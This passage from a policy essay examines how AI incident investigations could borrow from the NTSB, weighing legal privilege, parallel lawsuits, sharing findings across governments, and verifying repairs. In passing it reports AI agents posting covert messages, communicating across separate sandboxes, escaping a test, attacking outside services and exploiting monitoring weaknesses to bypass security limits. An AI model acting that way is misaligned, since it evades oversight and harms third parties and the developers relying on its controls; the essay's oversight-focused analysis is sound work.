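Evonik Degussa objected largely because it feared that publishing its own admissions would help the cartel's victims sue. An AI developer deciding how much to tell an investigator has the same worry.

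US law partly addresses this problem for transport accidents. It bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report covers. The board's rules define "report" narrowly as the document containing the board's own conclusions, including the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are separate, and courts often admit them. NTSB staff can testify about what they observed but can't give their opinions.

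Barring the board's conclusions from lawsuits makes cooperation less risky. Otherwise, those conclusions could decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a manufacturer would have good reason to argue over every sentence and tell its engineers to say as little as possible. What engineers tell the board is less protected, because the board publishes much of its evidence, often including interview transcripts, and a victim's lawyer can read these to decide whom to question.

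Victims cannot use the most authoritative account of what went wrong. They have to pay experts to prove the cause again, and the jury may never learn that the board agreed with them. The burden would be heavier after an AI incident, because there are few qualified experts and the developer holds most of the evidence. A court could reduce it by appointing its own expert with access to the same records.

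The bar on using NTSB reports as evidence covers only civil suits for damages, so it restricts prosecutors less than it restricts plaintiffs. But prosecutors can't call NTSB staff to give an opinion on the cause of an accident, and US rules of evidence generally make it hard to use an investigative report against a criminal defendant. Prosecutors therefore mostly have to gather their own evidence.

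Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, but a legislature would need different wording for AI. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, does not seek damages in the usual sense, so a bar with the NTSB's wording might not apply to it.

No equivalent bar currently covers AI incidents. In civil cases, federal courts can admit the findings of a legally authorised government investigation, while a private report such as METR's would probably face a hearsay objection. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to invite a private auditor and resist a government investigation.

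A British case may help in deciding which evidence investigators should give to police and which they should withhold. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham airshow, killing 11 people. Police asked the High Court for material held by the air accident investigators. The court ordered the release of film from cockpit cameras but not of the pilot's statements to the investigators. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

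Unlike the film, the statements existed only because the pilot had agreed to talk. After an AI incident, transcripts, logs and on-call records should be available to victims and prosecutors, but interviews given to investigators should not be used as evidence in court. Anyone who lies to the investigators or destroys evidence should lose that protection.

### How parallel lawsuits affect cooperation

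When Wijk and colleagues interviewed OpenAI's researchers in July and August, no government had yet sued the company over the incident. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182 on TechSpot, reported that Hawley had sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and that Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted answers to his own by 24 September. The FTC's demands and California's lawsuit followed. The next investigators would be dealing with a company whose lawyers now have to consider whether an answer to one body will contradict an answer to another.

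The letter with the 24 September deadline asked about the METR and Redwood inquiry itself, specifically whether OpenAI had restricted the auditors' access to any information (Capitol Releases, 2026). It also asked how the company had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. Litigants could try to obtain an auditor's notes and private reports too, so an auditor can't promise a witness that a conversation will stay confidential.

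Companies that investigate ordinary computer intrusions have already adapted to this risk. In 2020 a US judge ordered Capital One, a bank, to give its forensic report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues later interviewed more than 60 people who work on such breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation to keep it confidential, and discourage forensic firms from writing down recommendations or even producing a report. If AI developers do the same, future investigators may find much less in writing.

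Legal pressure can also produce information, as it apparently did in California's inquiry. The aim should be to keep the investigation and the lawsuit from damaging each other. Investigators could interview key employees first, under protection, while a court postpones questioning of the same people for perhaps 60 days. Meanwhile, the company would still have to preserve its records and hand them over to the other side. A much longer pause would be unfair to victims, who may need compensation soon.

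### Sharing findings with other authorities and companies

A state agency that learns of a danger to national security can do little about it alone. California's officials may forward critical safety incident reports to the federal government. But Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials can share from developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI. They give the example of important information that stays within an Illinois agency.

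The restriction matters because these assessments could describe early warnings that do not meet the definition of a reportable incident. The notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another in May might have been such a warning. Until legislatures change the law, a state office could ask each developer for permission to share its assessments with a named federal agency, and could also encourage the agency to ask the developer directly. If a developer refused both requests, there would at least be a record of its refusal.

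Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, provided they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Officials could not easily negotiate such an agreement during an emergency.

It also refers to regulatory authorities, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator, so an agreement might have to go through a body such as the FTC, with the institutes as its technical advisers. Negotiators should settle whether the recipient can use the information in a prosecution or must disclose it under freedom of information law. Otherwise the EU could receive a developer's final incident report and be unable to show the relevant part to the people in Washington or London who understand it best.

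Warnings to exposed companies should not wait for a report, or even for a firm conclusion about the cause. Other customers of the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited in July might have had the same flaw. A useful warning would name the affected versions, describe the traces an intruder leaves and explain how to fix the flaw, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

Other developers needed an early warning that agents in separate sandboxes can communicate through shared services, so that they could check their own tests. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. National cybersecurity agencies already send alerts to software users, but they would need a contact at each frontier developer to send this kind of notice. The sender should also ask for a reply to confirm that someone has read it.

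### Recommendations and their results

The NTSB cannot order changes, but it achieves a lot by following up on its recommendations. It has issued more than 15,000 since 1967, and by its own count recipients have acted favourably on about four in five. Each recommendation has a named recipient and a public status, such as "Open, Unacceptable Response". The board keeps corresponding with the recipient, for years if necessary, and closes the recommendation only when the board accepts what the recipient has done or gives up trying to persuade them.

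The figure of four in five includes some recommendations that were adopted very slowly. The board first called for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding in 1970. Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in December 2020. Publicity helped keep the proposal under consideration but did not get it adopted quickly. The board also judges many responses to its recommendations from documents the recipients supply, and relies on regulators to inspect the equipment.

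The CSRB's record is shorter and harder to assess. Its three reports made 54 recommendations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it in the board's report on Microsoft. Microsoft then published its own progress reports. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and no public register recorded independent checks on whether the recommendations had been carried out.

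The 2026 AI cases mostly look more like the CSRB's record.

| Case | Company's response | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards | METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Published a long plan of action | Outside the scope of the METR and Redwood inquiry |
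| Four intrusions by Anthropic's models | Announced changes to security and training | METR's review was not on its list of publications in late November |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised the report within three weeks | METR reviewed both versions |

The unverified monitoring repairs matter most. The Straits Times reported that one weakness might have let Codex agents, OpenAI's programming tools, bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI's statement covered flaws in its production safeguards, which leaves some doubt about any flaws elsewhere. METR also found several new vulnerabilities when it tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

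The sabotage report is a better precedent, although the reviews covered a document rather than a system. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It also promised an update if Anthropic's public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinions. Outsiders could therefore see how the text had improved after criticism. But METR had also recommended further research, including on whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A revised document doesn't show whether anyone has done that research.

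### Checking that repairs work

A recommendation should specify who must do what, by when, and what evidence would show it has worked. For July, a government investigator might have written the following.

| Recommendation | Owner at OpenAI | Deadline | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop agents in separate sandboxes from communicating | Head of infrastructure | 30 days | An outside team, given two agents and a week, can't pass a message between them |
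| Give someone on call the authority to stop a test after an escape | Chief executive | 30 days | In an unannounced drill, staff stop the run within ten minutes |
| Remove or mark exercises that may have no solution | Head of evaluations | 60 days | Outside experts check a random sample of the remaining exercises |
| Store agents' logs where agents can't change them | Head of security | 90 days | Testers with administrator access to the test system fail to alter the logs |

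The drill would cover a problem that a software test would miss. According to California, OpenAI detected the September escape quickly but was slow to stop the run, so better detection alone would not have helped much.

Testers need to repeat the original attack first, but this is a weak check because a narrow repair can block one route and leave a similar one open. They should also look for new routes. METR's July proposal, as described by The Decoder, includes checking whether a developer's changes would remove the cause in training. Testers should report how much testing they did, because if they plant 50 examples of bad behaviour and the monitoring catches all of them, it could still be missing about 6% of similar cases.

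The investigators should return about six months later to repeat the tests, because companies replace their models and software so often that a repair can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A different team could make the return visit if the original investigators helped design the repair.

The agency should publish a register that lists each repair as accepted, refused, reported complete by the company, or independently verified. Most of the 2026 repairs would be listed as reported complete by the company. If a repair is too sensitive to describe, the register can give only its number, owner, deadline and status.

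A company may ignore a fact-finding body's recommendation. The body can publish the refusal and tell a regulator, but someone else, such as a court, has to enforce the change. FTC settlements over poor data security have often required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, and a court could order OpenAI to accept similar checks if California wins its lawsuit. The investigators' list of unfinished repairs would be a sensible starting point for that order, if the law allows their findings to be used in court.
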